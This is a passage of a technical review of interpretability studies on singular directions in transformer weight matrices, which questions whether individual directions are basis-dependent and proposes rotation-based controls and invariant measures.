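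A value of $S$ means little without a baseline. If the two dot products in each term were independent Gaussian noise and the singular values were all equal, $S$ would be about $(2/\pi)^2\approx0.41$. With the same noise but singular values that decline evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 0.6, as in the earlier illustration, $S$ would be about 0.26, so a spread-out spectrum produces some sparsity by itself.

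Franco and colleagues controlled for this by randomly rotating the matrices $U$ and $V$ while keeping the singular values, and the fall in $S$ disappeared. They also found that the largest contributions often came from some of the smallest singular values, the opposite of what a few dominant singular values would produce. Together, these results rule out the spectrum as the explanation in Pythia.

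Comparisons with random rotations of $U$ and $V$ don't establish that each singular direction is special. The rotations produce a different QK matrix, one the trained tokens were never adapted to, so sparsity could disappear because the learned match between queries and keys is gone. Contributions from small singular values are also a concern, because the gaps between those values are usually the smallest and their singular vectors the least stable.

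A joint rotation within a close group avoids the first problem. Suppose two singular values both equal 2, and the query token lies along $u_1$ and the key token along $v_1$, each with length one. The two terms are 2 and 0, so $S=0.5$, the minimum for two terms. Rotating both pairs together by 45 degrees leaves the matrix and the total score unchanged, but the terms become 1 and 1, and $S$ rises to 1. Sparsity can therefore distinguish between bases that give the same weight matrix. Running this comparison on the close groups of Pythia's heads would test individual directions, and repeating it on neighbouring checkpoints would show whether the sparse directions stay the same.

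The evidence for GPT-2 is weaker. It covers 128 prompts of the same kind, with varied names, objects and wording, and uses a different measure, the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the relative attention. This number was small for most heads, and for Pythia it was typically one to four. But the number can be small without any sparsity. If the terms are 5, 4, −4 and −3, the total is 2, and one term is enough to reach it, yet $S$ is 0.97. Franco and colleagues don't report the rotated comparison for GPT-2.

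The same group has since built a method that traces circuits using individual singular directions. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) treat what one earlier component writes along one singular vector of a QK matrix as a candidate signal. They remove candidates, starting with the most important, until the head stops attending to the token. Most of the signals they found in three tasks used only one singular direction.

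A language model then described tens of thousands of these signals from the contexts that activated them most. The descriptions matched strongly activating contexts better than random contexts for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. This comparison tests whether a direction responds to something describable. To test whether singular directions are more describable than their neighbours, an analyst would run the same procedure on rotated directions from the same group.

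### Learned masks over singular directions

Ahmad and colleagues approach individual directions through behaviour. They give every singular direction in GPT-2 small a mask $m_i$ between 0 and 1 and train the masks to minimize

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,p_{\mathcal M}\big)+\lambda\sum_i m_i .$$

The KL divergence measures how far the masked model's predictions $p_{\mathcal M}$ are from the original predictions $p$, and the second term pushes masks towards zero. In the OV and MLP matrices, a masked direction receives its input from a slightly altered prompt with a different answer, so the masks identify the directions that carry the difference between the two prompts. In the QK matrices, masking only shrinks the direction's term.

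| Task | Directions with a mask below 0.01 | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and full model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person receiving something | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 and 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Complete a date with a later year | 95.2% | 0.23 | Not reported | 0.33 |
| Choose "he" or "she" | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 and 0.77 | 0.86 |

A small number of directions is enough to reproduce most of the behaviour for names and pronouns. For dates, the exact-match score of 0.33 is hard to reconcile with the description of the impact as minimal.

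Ahmad and colleagues learned all their masks in one fixed basis of singular vectors, and they list this restriction among their limitations. They say that the learned selection has a lower KL divergence than "random SVD baselines", but the appendix they cite gives no figures for these baselines. An analyst could test the basis by writing each matrix as $(UR)(R^\top\Sigma R)(VR)^\top$, masking the rotated directions, and comparing how many directions each basis needs for the same KL divergence. Rotating all 64 directions at random would tend to spread any small set of useful ones over the whole basis, so rotating only within groups of close singular values would again be the sharper comparison.

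In the QK matrix of head 6 in layer 9, they identify three roles: the first singular direction picks out the first token of the text, the seventh separates people from actions, and the 28th marks named people. The seventh term adds 3.52 on average to the attention score of people's names and −4.44 to that of words such as "went" and "gave". The signs of these contributions are meaningful because each contribution includes both singular vectors of the pair, so flipping the signs of both leaves it unchanged. Whether the 28th direction is distinct from its neighbours depends on the gaps between their singular values, which they don't report.

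Head 1 in layer 9 is a harder case for separate subfunctions. In prompts such as "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13", the 31st direction gave its highest attention to the last digits of the year in every case. The third direction did so in 99.8% of cases, and the 26th, 59th, 37th and 32nd in between 73% and 91%. Ahmad and colleagues interpret this as a redundant ensemble of directions. A single function that doesn't lie along the singular vectors would look much the same, because several terms would each contain part of it. Mixing is most likely between neighbouring ranks, such as 31 and 32. If a rotation could concentrate the effect in one direction, the number of subfunctions would depend on the choice of basis.

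The pronoun experiments give better evidence, and they also show that a direction's top tokens can be misleading. The first singular direction of the OV matrix of head 7 in layer 11 has a singular value of 22.07, and its top tokens are "herself", "Her" and "her". But its average activation was 0.755 in masculine prompts and 0.774 in feminine ones, so it favours feminine words in both, and its learned mask was almost zero. The first direction in head 9 of layer 10 does distinguish the prompts, with average activations of −0.273 in masculine ones and 0.652 in feminine ones.

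Ahmad and colleagues then replaced the activations of the gender-related directions with their averages from prompts of the other gender. At natural strength, this changed 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she" but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he". Doubling the strength raised the shares to 100% and 67%, and both were 100% at five times the natural strength. The results at natural strength are the most informative, because any output vector that favours one pronoun will determine the prediction if it is long enough. The intervention adds up the contributions of several directions, so it is better evidence for their combined effect than for the role of each one.

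### Truncation against random subspaces

Deleting whole subspaces avoids having to choose a basis. Mehendale and Chopra (2026) used this approach in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* to study grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and only much later generalizes. They trained a small MLP and a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 97, then kept only the leading singular directions of each weight matrix. These directions preserved at least 99.26% of test accuracy, whereas random subspaces of equal rank preserved 22.7% in the MLP and at most 12.5% in the transformer.

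This is good evidence that the leading subspace contains the solution. It doesn't support interpretations of individual vectors, because rotating the basis of the kept subspace leaves the truncated matrix unchanged. Part of the leading subspace's advantage also comes from random subspaces retaining less of the matrix's squared norm. Rescaling the random versions to the same norm would remove some of this imbalance.

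The number of directions a solution needs depends on the criterion. In the MLP trained with squared error, the number that preserved 99% of test accuracy fell from about 110 to 65 of 128 between steps 12,500 and 20,000. Over the same period, the typical margin between the right answer's output and the highest output for a wrong answer grew more than fourfold, so the outputs could contain larger errors without changing an answer. When Mehendale and Chopra required the outputs to stay within 10% of their original values, the MLP needed about 122 directions both before generalizing and at step 20,000. Under this stricter rule, the transformer's weight matrices, apart from those in attention, needed only 8 to 13 by the end of training. A claim that a function occupies $k$ dimensions should therefore state the error the analyst allowed.

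In their comparison of seeds, the top 60 directions of the MLP's first layer spanned subspaces that overlapped no more between seeds than random ones, with a mean cosine of 0.466 against 0.487. But after they fitted a rotation between two seeds' hidden activations, one network's output layer could decode the other's activations at 95.8% accuracy, compared with 1.0% without the rotation. The same procedure failed for random networks and for networks trained on a different task. The representation was therefore stable across runs up to a rotation, even though the orientation of the weight subspaces varied arbitrarily from run to run.

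### A claim built from invariants

An analyst can avoid singular vectors altogether and build a claim from quantities that already pass the test. In *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, Miguel Bento does this for the influence of position on attention. Bento measures how much a rotary head's QK matrix at each distance $\Delta$, $W_Q^\top R_\Delta W_K$, differs from the one at distance zero:

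$$\rho=\frac1{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{\Delta\in\mathcal D}\frac{\|W_Q^\top(R_\Delta-I)W_K\|^2}{\|W_Q^\top W_K\|^2}.$$

The set $\mathcal D$ contains the distances 1, 2, 4 and so on up to the context length. Doubling the distance at each step suits rotary encoding because its rotation rates also form a geometric sequence.

For a head with one coordinate pair and identity matrices for $W_Q$ and $W_K$, a rotation by $\theta$ contributes $2(1-\cos\theta)$. This is 0.01 for a rotation of 0.1 radians and 4 for a half turn, so a head that relies on slowly rotating pairs has a low $\rho$. If $\rho$ is zero, the attention scores for any given input are the same at every sampled distance.

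The permitted changes of query and key coordinates leave every QK matrix in the formula unchanged, and rotating the residual stream doesn't affect the norms. Sign choices and ties between singular values don't affect the result because the formula doesn't depend on any individual singular vector. The analyst still has to fold in the learned normalization scales first, as with singular vectors.

Bento compared $\rho$ with how strongly each head behaves as an induction head, one that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Induction heads match content wherever it occurs, so they should depend little on distance.

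| Model | Rank correlation between $\rho$ and induction score | Range of $\rho$ containing the 10 strongest induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | Lowest 14% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | Lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | Lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | Lowest 30% |

The correlations are substantial for a number that requires no data, but $\rho$ measures only what a head could do. Many heads with a low $\rho$ aren't induction heads, and a head with a high $\rho$ may still not use position on a given text.

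Bento also points out that $\rho$ can change even when the head's behaviour doesn't. Adding the same amount to all of a query's scores leaves its attention unchanged, but a term in the QK matrix that does this would enlarge the denominator and lower $\rho$. Bento expects weight decay to keep such terms small. Measuring the keys' variation around their mean on real text would remove them, but it would also make $\rho$ depend on data.

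In a trial application, Bento used $\rho$ to decide which heads of Mistral-7B to modify with YaRN, which extends the length of text a model can handle. Modifying only the half of the heads with the highest $\rho$ gave a perplexity of 12.92 on short texts, compared with 19.37 for modifying all of them and 7.63 for the original model. Modifying any half of the heads would probably do less damage than modifying all of them, but Bento does not report a comparison with a random half.
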